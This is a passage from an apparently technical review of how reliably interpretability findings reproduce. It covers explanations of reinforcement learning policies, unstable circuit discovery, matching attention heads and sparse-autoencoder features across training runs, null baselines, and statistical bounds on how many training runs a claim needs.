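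In small environments, researchers can avoid sampling episodes altogether. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state by a few separate factors, which for a simulated taxi are its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Its algorithm starts from one state, changes one factor by one step, and checks whether the policy still chooses the same action. If it does, the algorithm continues outwards from the new state; otherwise it records a boundary. The result is the exact connected region in which the action stays the same, along with the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. The region can include states that no episode would reach.

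When the fully trained taxi agent picked up a passenger, the region contained three states that differed only in the destination, as expected, since the destination doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick someone up. When the same agent drove south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent chose the wrong direction from the same starting point, and changing any one factor by a step changed its action. But the size of the region alone doesn't measure competence. When an untrained network drove into a wall, its region contained nine states, three times as many as the trained agent's region for its correct pick-up.

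Each region explains one decision, but any two regions are either identical or share no states. A researcher could therefore map all of the policy's actions by repeating the search until every state belonged to a region. This is feasible only if the states are discrete and fairly few. The regions also depend on the factors the researcher chose, and they are harder to interpret if those factors are raw pixels. Even a complete map describes only what the policy does, not which parts of the network produce that behavior.

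### When a highlighted object is not the cause

Saliency maps seem to show why an agent acts as well as what it does. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used these maps to explain agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. In 40 of the claims, the researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour rather than only describing where it was focusing. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

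Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers make stricter claims, stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims by changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new screen. Most saliency methods instead blur or mask pixels, which can produce images the game would never show.

The first claim concerned tunnels in Breakout. If the player clears a channel through the bricks, the ball can bounce around above the wall and score repeatedly. The maps highlighted such a tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If it was, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

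Lapuschkin and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from six training runs, in which relevance shifted towards the tunnels as the agents improved. They used different agents and another kind of map, so the experiment by Atrey and colleagues doesn't refute their conclusion. But they measured relevance only for tunnels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks, so the networks may have been responding to the corners of the screen rather than to tunnels. When they analysed the same six agents with a gradient-based method, the tunnels had no weight in the maps.

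The other two claims came from Amidar, a maze game. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, while the highlighting stayed much the same. So the agent did depend on the score display, as the maps suggested, but the maps showed little about how. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more strongly as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames found at most a weak relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on saliency.

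These tests covered one trained agent per game, so they give little evidence of how often saliency maps mislead. They do show that a plausible reading of a map can be false, and that experimenters can discover this by changing whatever the agent supposedly depends on.

### Before an account counts as policy-level

Let e(s) be the action that an account predicts in state s. Its fidelity is

F_μ = P(e(s) = π(s)), for s drawn from μ,

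where μ is the distribution of test states. A figure such as 99% means little until the researcher specifies μ, and one choice of μ is not enough.

The first test of an account should use episodes that played no part in building it. Splitting individual states at random gives a weaker test, because consecutive states in an episode are often nearly identical, and the same state can end up in both the training and test sets. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) fitted decision trees to artificial policies for a 20-by-20 maze. They drew 10,000 states at random, held out a tenth, and required at least 99% accuracy on that tenth. The maze has at most 400 positions, so almost every held-out state must also have appeared in the training data. This did no harm in their study, since the sample covered practically the whole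 maze, but in a larger environment the same procedure could make an account look better than it is.

An account that makes no mistakes in 300 independent held-out episodes could still fail in up to about 1% of episodes, at 95% confidence. The researcher should therefore report the most serious disagreements separately, as well as the average.

The second test should use altered states, which the policy would seldom or never reach on its own. Suitable examples are the Atari game states that Avery and colleagues altered, in which equally good agents often chose different moves. Fidelity may well be lower in such states. Shefin and colleagues tested their graphs on agents both under attack and in normal operation, and report errors in estimated risk of up to 33.5%. If the account also names a cause, such as a tunnel or a hidden unit, the researcher has to change that cause and check that the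 behaviour changes as predicted.

Finally, the account needs a stated region in which it applies. For example, in their simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and then proved that it never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays within set limits. Extending this proof from the tree to the network would require evidence that the two agree throughout that region.

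Suppose a researcher claims that a T-maze agent always turns according to unit 7. To test this, the researcher would overwrite the unit at several points along the corridor, first in episodes that weren't used to find it, and then in corridors longer than those used in training. If this reliably reverses the turn only in corridors of up to 30 squares, the account covers this agent only in those corridors.

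## Measuring the pattern and matching it between models

A circuit search might give two different results on a single trained network, so different results on two networks don't by themselves show that the networks work differently. Comparing models therefore requires an estimate of how much the measurement varies within each model, a rule for deciding which parts of the two models correspond, and an estimate of how similar two models look when none of their parts correspond.

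### Several circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for a good explanation lead to a unique one. They trained networks to compute Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one candidate met the criteria. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network in causal tests, and a single algorithm matched different parts of the network.

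For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" either as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same outputs, and in a network with enough hidden units, the internal values may fit both descriptions.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data would not determine it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this problem in neural networks. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to separate rival explanations. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient by itself.

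Suppose units 7 and 12 of a T-maze agent both store the light, and the agent turns correctly as long as either is intact. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either unit, and both answers would be correct. If one researcher reports unit 7 for this agent and another reports unit 12 for an exact copy, the two agents will seem to work differently. Removing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, and only removing both together would reveal the redundancy.

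### Circuits as estimates from a sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. Automatic searches often score a network's edges, which are the connections between its components. Given an input x and a corrupted version x′, for instance with a name changed, the score of edge e is

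S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

where Y measures the output and Mₑ is the value that the edge carries. In other words, the researcher runs the network on x, gives this one edge the value it would have on x′, and records how much the output changes. The search averages these scores over many inputs and keeps the edges that matter most, so a different set of inputs may produce a different circuit.

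The usual measure of agreement between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

Méloux and colleagues searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for circuits behind three simple language tasks. They could compute edge scores exactly only for GPT-2 small, where an edge's score typically varied across inputs by about half its average. Most searches use a faster gradient-based approximation, and with one such method the variation often exceeded the average.

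They then repeated the whole search on 100 resampled datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. It was higher for new datasets of the same kind (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). A resampled dataset contains duplicates and omits about 37% of the original examples on average, so less varied data may cause part of the instability.

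The researcher's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, on a task that requires a year later than a given one, two changes to the settings produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36, so a low index can reflect a difference in size as well as in content. Yet the two circuits were about equally faithful, each disagreeing with the full model on roughly a fifth of the inputs.

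Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since more data or better approximations might remove some of it. Their searches all used one family of methods, and switching to another family can change the circuit even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks reached 0.56. If one model were analysed with EAP-IG and the next with RelP, differences between their circuits would therefore reflect the methods more than the models.

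### 15,840 ways to analyse one model

Researchers make many such choices at once. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small names the person who receives something, and varied seven choices together: the search objective, the way of removing an edge, the corrupted inputs, the metric for judging a circuit, the threshold for its size, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

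One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 yielded a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how large it is. Mahale's motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would file an incompatible one.

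Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. With the nine claims that occurred, the highest possible figure is 88.9%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of combinations, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 4%. If every analyst used the same metric, the most influential choice, 59.4% of pairs would still disagree.

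The circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts hardly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Circuits that perform the same computation by different routes should succeed and fail together, so the searches were not simply finding interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the searches do find something about the model. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones, but only because a random circuit that large touches nearly every component and so nearly always yields the same claim.

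Mahale studied one model and one task, and planned a second experiment on Pythia-160m. More than half of the combinations yielded no circuit, and one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the rest, instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% also counts every combination equally, although some are probably much more common in practice, so it does not estimate how often two actual research teams would disagree. The study gives a reason to hold every setting fixed when comparing models, and then to repeat the comparison under other defensible settings.

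### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy for one source of variation, the choice of examples. Their method can be added to any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
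3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise, abstain.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, no decision to include or exclude a component would change after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers a single edit. For larger datasets, which allow more deletion, they report guarantees of up to 59 edits.

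Dropping the unstable components made the circuits smaller. On the recipient task, certified circuits for GPT-2 small used 58% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were just as accurate. For an image classifier, circuits for single classes recognised 95% of pictures of their class, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. But this test contains only pictures of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always chose that class would score 100%. A circuit that is more accurate than the full network also fails to reproduce the network's mistakes, which an explanation should account for.

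The certificate guarantees that the result does not depend on a few examples. It doesn't show whether the circuit is correct, unlike proofs that test an explanation of a given model. For example, a search that ignored the data and always returned the same ten edges would have all ten certified. The certificate also doesn't cover the other choices that Mahale varied, rule out a different circuit that explains the model equally well, or extend to a network trained from another seed.

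### Arbitrary numbers and arbitrary axes

Even when a measurement is perfectly stable, units in one model still have to be matched to their counterparts in another. Unit numbers are arbitrary, so they cannot identify counterparts, and location in the network is often no more useful. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three training runs began from the same random network but had different data orders, tokenizers and starting embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). All three developed induction heads, but no two runs had one in the same position. When the starting network had already trained on English, the positions mostly coincided, with a Jaccard index of 0.83 to 0.87. The heads that the runs shared were exactly the ones the starting network already had, so the positions matched because the runs inherited the same heads.

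In some parts of a network, the axes are arbitrary too. The components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. Let h be this list, written as a vector, and let a component read it through a weight matrix W. Now rotate the vector with a matrix R and adjust the weights to compensate:

h′ = Rh and W′ = WRᵀ, so W′h′ = WRᵀRh = Wh.

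The component receives the same input as before, although every number in the stream may have changed. If the researcher also rotates whatever the components write into the stream, the network's output stays the same. (The normalisation steps between layers permit this once their adjustable factors have been absorbed into the weights.)

For example, one network might represent a left light as (1, 0) and a right light as (−1, 0), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). A rotation turns one code into the other. But if hidden units each apply a nonlinear function, rotating them would generally change what the network computes. Researchers can still renumber these units, and can also rescale them if the function is ReLU.

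Circuits can also differ in how many parts they have. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m on the recipient task, where all ten were 91 to 99% accurate. A set of heads passed the test if it carried the answer on at least 90% of prompts. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the tenth, the smallest set the search found had five. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and a head just below it in one run may have nearly the same effect as a head just above it in another.

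### Best matches and one-to-one matches

A common way to compare components is to describe each one by a vector, such as its responses to a fixed set of inputs, and compute the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the similarities between three heads of model A and three heads of model B are as follows:

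| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Best-match similarity is the average of the highest values in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and the average is 0.85. The highest values in each column average 0.75, so the result depends on which model comes first. In one-to-one matching, each head has only one partner, and the pairs are those with the highest total similarity, usually found with the Hungarian algorithm. Here the pairs are A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, and the average is 0.75.

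Which rule is better depends on the claim. Best match is appropriate if the claim is that every model has a head that does a certain job, because it then makes no difference that model A has two such heads and model B only one. But the extra head is an exception to the claim that the models divide their work in the same way, and best match would hide it.

### Attention heads in retrained language models

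Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, applied best-match similarity to 26 configurations of small GPT-style language models. They trained each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each configuration of the twelve-layer GPT-2 small five times. The configurations varied in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether the model had any layers besides attention.

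They described each head by its attention pattern, a table showing how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. For a head h in one model, they computed the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of every head j in the same layer of another model n, and averaged over a set of prompts to get s(h, j). The stability of h is the best match, averaged over the other N − 1 models:

S(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, j).

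Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay (steadily pulling the weights towards zero), made heads more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and barely changed their performance. It helped much less in two- and four-layer models, except those with only attention layers. So a training setting with almost no effect on performance can change how universal a network's parts appear.

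The similarity expected by chance complicates these results. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model and found that those in early and late layers resemble one another most. A first-layer head may therefore match one in another model well only because most first-layer heads are alike, and some of the dip in the middle layers could reflect greater variety among their heads.

Prompt length also affects the chance level. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree on it. If two heads each attend to a single token at every step and disagree on every token after the first, their similarity on an n-token prompt is 1/n, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to fifty tokens, and the higher minimum similarity on short prompts may explain part of that drop.

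The residual stream scored higher than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different measure for it, centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations. The two measures have different scales and chance levels, so it is hard to say how much steadier the stream is. The result is still plausible, because different contributions from individual heads can add up to similar totals in the stream.

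### Features that reappear in part

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for directions in a network's internal values instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite these values as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Its training also depends on a seed, so two autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features.

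*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Best-match and one-to-one matching identified nearly the same set of features.

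These percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different models, and they also depend on how agreement is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the fraction of features with a best match above 0.7 and a stricter count of shared features. An autoencoder has an encoder, which detects each feature, and a decoder, which holds the directions it adds back. The stricter count includes a feature only if comparing encoders and comparing decoders give the same match.

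Gerasimov and colleagues also examined the features that did not reappear. These were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they spanned nearly the same region in every autoencoder, but each run divided that region into different directions. A researcher who claims that "the model has a feature for X" may therefore be describing one of several ways to divide a stable region.

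Even features that point the same way need not do the same thing, since they can be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from another autoencoder, and compared the changes in the model's output. If δ is the change from removing the feature and δ′ the change from removing its partner, the pair passes when

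Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

with the sums running over a set of images. Depending on the model, the layer and the number of features, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li paired features with those of an autoencoder whose directions had stayed random, or shuffled the partners among trained features. In another check, Li kept every direction but scrambled the encoder. All pairs then had a cosine similarity of exactly 1, and none passed.

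### Rotations between training runs

Li compared autoencoders of the same model, while McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared autoencoders of separately trained models, using nine runs of Pythia-70m and a tiny transformer that checks brackets. In Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features matched a feature in another run's autoencoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. By that standard, the runs had learned almost the same features.

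But an autoencoder from one run usually failed on the internal values of another. McCann measured its success by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. Most scores were negative, which is worse than always predicting the average. McCann then looked for the rotation R that best aligned the two runs' internal values A and B on the same texts, by minimising ‖BR − A‖. Applying this one rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the axes of one run could not be used to predict those of another.

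Rotation makes the features of two runs match better but doesn't make them interchangeable, so the evidence doesn't fully support McCann's conclusion that features are universal up to rotation. In the tiny transformer, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and correlations as the model's own values, so good reconstruction doesn't require shared features. A stricter check compared whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation on this check was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

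The high cosine similarities are also puzzling. If the axes of two runs differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should match no better than random directions until that rotation is corrected. In 512 dimensions, the width of Pythia-70m, the best match among 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.16, far below 0.9. Computing the same score for an autoencoder with untrained directions would show whether something other than shared features produces the high similarities.

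### How similar unrelated networks look

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. A search through hidden units can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each unit of a T-maze agent is high or low at random in each episode, regardless of the light. The chance that a given unit perfectly separates left from right lights in ten episodes is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. An agent with 512 such units would have, on average, one that looks like a perfect light detector.

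Testing more episodes solves this problem, but it doesn't help when an untrained network really contains the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple classifier, trained on the internal values of a randomly initialised BERT, that could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. That result cannot show that BERT learned about sentiment in training. If a method finds a pattern as often in untrained networks as in trained ones, the finding is evidence about the method, the architecture or the inputs rather than about what the networks learned in training.

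The remedy is to run the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the supposed mechanism. *PhysSAE* (2026) does this for networks that solve equations from physics. For each equation, its null comparison includes five untrained networks of the same architecture and networks trained on other equations. Each goes through every step of the analysis, including the training of its own autoencoder. A result for the trained network counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the null results. An easier test, which shuffles a physical quantity's values among points in space and time, proved useless because shuffling destroys smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed.

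The choice of null network determines what a positive result means. An untrained network shows what the architecture and inputs provide alone, while one trained on another task also shows what training in general provides. In the T-maze, a researcher could apply the swap test to untrained agents and to agents trained in a maze where the light is irrelevant. If many of these also had a unit that reversed the turn, finding such a unit in all ten competent agents would not show that they had developed it to solve the task.

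A null comparison also has to include every selection step. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any layer of the other model, stability rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. A study that reports the best of 144 pairs of layers should therefore also use the best of 144 in its null comparison.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that even this correction can mislead. Earlier work had found that image and language models represent the world more similarly as they grow. Later researchers reported that one measure of this trend largely disappeared after correction for chance. They had estimated the chance level by pairing images with the wrong captions and taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues found that the chance level of such a maximum rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses,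 so the correction can lower some models' scores more than others'. In one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they instead compared the middle layers or the last layers, chosen without regard to the score, the trend kept its original direction after correction.

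## How many training runs are needed, and what their agreement shows

Once researchers can measure a pattern reliably and recognise it in different networks, they have to decide how many networks to train. Ten competent T-maze agents that all hold the light in a single hidden unit don't rule out a training procedure in which a fifth of competent agents do something else. Such a procedure would still produce ten agents that all use a single unit about 11% of the time.

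### The bound from runs that agree

Let p be the share of exceptions, meaning competent models from the procedure that lack the pattern. Each run shows the pattern with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all show it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which complete agreement would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. For a larger number of runs n, the bound is roughly 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three.

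If one run is an exception, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one exception:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Runs | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The bound first falls below 5% at 59 runs without an exception, or at 93 runs with one. For a single agent, as in the Minecraft study discussed later, the bound is 95%. Some researchers report two-sided intervals instead, as *Optimal finite-copy readout of three-qubit entanglement with state retention* (2026) does for measurements in quantum physics. These intervals split the 5% error between the two ends, which raises the upper bound for ten agreeing runs to 31%.

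*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for a detector of AI-written text that has raised no false alarms, and cautions that the bound is not a probability that p lies below some value. The 95% means that, over many repeated studies, at least 95% of bounds calculated this way would be at least as high as the true share. A sample without exceptions also does not show that p is zero, a point that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces to a 1983 discussion of medical risks by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

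To support the claim that at least 90% of competent T-maze agents have such a unit, a researcher needs 29 runs without an exception. In practice, 29 may be too few. If 5% of competent agents lacked the unit, the claim would be correct, but all 29 runs would produce one only 23% of the time. A researcher who expects occasional exceptions should therefore plan a larger sample that allows for some exceptions.

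### Conditions on the sample

The formula assumes that the runs are independent draws from the stated procedure. Models can share random choices, which makes them not independent. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares policies for a robot arm trained on five different amounts of data. For the two kinds of policy trained from scratch, the seed also fixes the starting weights, so all the seed-0 models begin from the same weights. Five such models provide only one independent draw of starting weights. For the two pretrained kinds, the seed changes only the noise and the order of the data, so even a large sample can't show how another pretraining run would have turned out.

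The researcher also has to fix the pattern and the threshold for detecting it before counting the agents that show it. Suppose there are 20 candidate patterns, each missing from 26% of agents. Any one pattern then has a 5% chance of appearing in all ten agents. If the patterns are independent, the chance that at least one appears in all ten is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A pattern found by searching through candidates therefore has to be tested on new runs before the bound applies.

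The number of runs must not depend on the results either. A researcher who trains agents in batches of ten, and adjusts the settings whenever an exception appears, will eventually get a batch without exceptions, and the usual bound would be misleading for that batch. Researchers who want to use the results so far to decide when to stop need a sequential method.

### Runs that failed to learn the task

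Researchers often discard runs that failed to learn the task. This is reasonable if their claim is about competent models, but they need to report how many they discarded. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi by copying an expert policy. The networks differed only in their seeds. Eighty-two always completed the required five jobs, and the other 18 sometimes or always failed.

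Suppose all 82 successful policies had shared some pattern, and nobody had examined the other 18. The upper bound on the rate of exceptions would be 3.6% among successful policies, but about 26% among all policies the training procedure produces, because all 18 unexamined policies might lack the pattern. If a paper reports only the 82 successes, readers can't calculate the second bound.

The failures also help to explain what the pattern does. If most unsuccessful T-maze agents also had a hidden unit that stored the light, having the unit would not separate success from failure. Those agents might be failing to use the stored light at the junction.

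Choosing the competence threshold after seeing the results creates a less obvious bias. Suppose the only agent without such a unit turns correctly in 82% of episodes. Raising the threshold from 80% to 85% would exclude that agent and leave no exceptions to the pattern. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) criticised a related practice, in which reinforcement learning researchers sometimes reported only the best few of several runs.

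### Equal scores, different models

Henderson and colleagues also showed how much performance itself can vary. They trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split the runs, so some are bound to show a large difference, but using five runs was normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five seeds.

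Models with nearly equal scores on one test can also differ widely on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but do not imply each other.

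McCoy's 100 models seem to fall into groups that use different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses syntax and another that relies on something close to a list of the words in each sentence. Later work found that the two groups occupy separate low-error regions of weight space. A researcher who studied only one model could have described its method as the way BERT solves the task.

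In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models may behave very differently on other data. The researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 with 50 different random seeds. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Setting a high threshold of competence therefore does not guarantee that the models above it are alike.

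### Twenty seeds in each of three architectures

The sample size depends on which architectures the claim covers. Suppose a researcher trains 20 T-maze agents in each of three architectures, and all 60 have the hidden unit. The bound is 13.9% for a claim about one of these architectures (n = 20) and 4.9% for a claim about all three weighted equally (n = 60).

For a claim about architectures in general, n is only 3, because training 20 more agents with one of those architectures provides no evidence about a fourth architecture. Even if the researcher had drawn the three at random from all the architectures the claim covers, up to 63% of architectures could be exceptions. In practice, researchers choose architectures because they are popular or convenient, so this bound may be too optimistic. The agreement may also come from something all three architectures share, which more seeds would not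 reveal.

Survey statisticians handle intermediate cases with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of models in each group and ρ is the correlation between two models from the same group. With 60 models in groups of 20, this gives 60 if ρ is 0 and 3 if ρ is 1.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 models all started from the same pretrained BERT, so they sample the second stage of training 100 times but the first only once. D'Amour and colleagues varied both stages. They pretrained BERT five times and then trained each copy 20 times on smaller tasks. One task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and they measured how much each model relied on stereotypes about men's and women's occupations. Models from the same pretrained copy tended to be alike. The reported variances imply a ρ of about 0.26, so the 100 models gave about as much information about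 average reliance on stereotypes as 17 independent models would. For accuracy on the pronoun task, ρ was about 0.71, which makes the 100 models equivalent to about 7 independent ones. These figures are rough because there were only five pretrained copies.

Having many test examples can also make a sample seem larger than it is. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that reasons in writing before deciding whether to join a conversation. They measured how much its decisions depended on the content of that reasoning. To do this, they compared how often decisions changed when they replaced all the reasoning with filler text and when they only cut it off halfway. After training with a reward for correct decisions, the measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with different seeds. Each result was statistically significant across the test examples, but the signs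 differed. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, not the test example, as the unit of evidence about a reward.

The explanation tool can add another level of variation. Sparse autoencoders also vary with their own seeds, so a study that trains only one per model cannot separate this variation from differences between the models.

### Whether equally good agents act alike

In their comparison of Atari agents, Avery and colleagues measured how similarly an algorithm's agents act when the game changes, which they call interventional robustness. For each of the eight algorithms in each of the three games, an eleventh agent played to supply 30 states for the other ten. The researchers altered each state in dozens of ways (88 in Space Invaders, 70 in Amidar and 39 in Breakout), such as by moving the player or deleting a column of bricks. They tried to keep the rules intact, so that a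 person could easily have kept playing.

Their measure uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the agents' average action distribution minus the average entropy of their individual distributions. If each agent chooses one definite action, the second part is zero. The divergence is then

H = −Σ fₐ log₂ fₐ,

where fₐ is the share of agents that choose action a. The similarity score for N agents is

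R = 1 − H / log₂ N.

Suppose seven of the ten agents move left, two move right and one shoots. Then H = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.16 bits, and R = 1 − H/log₂ 10 = 1 − 1.16/3.32 = 0.65. R is 1 if all ten agents choose the same action and 0 if they all choose different ones.

The table shows the average R on altered states after training on 10 million frames. The last row, which is not from the study, gives the expected score for ten agents that choose uniformly at random among each game's actions (ten in Amidar, four in Breakout and six in Space Invaders).

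| Algorithm | Amidar | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
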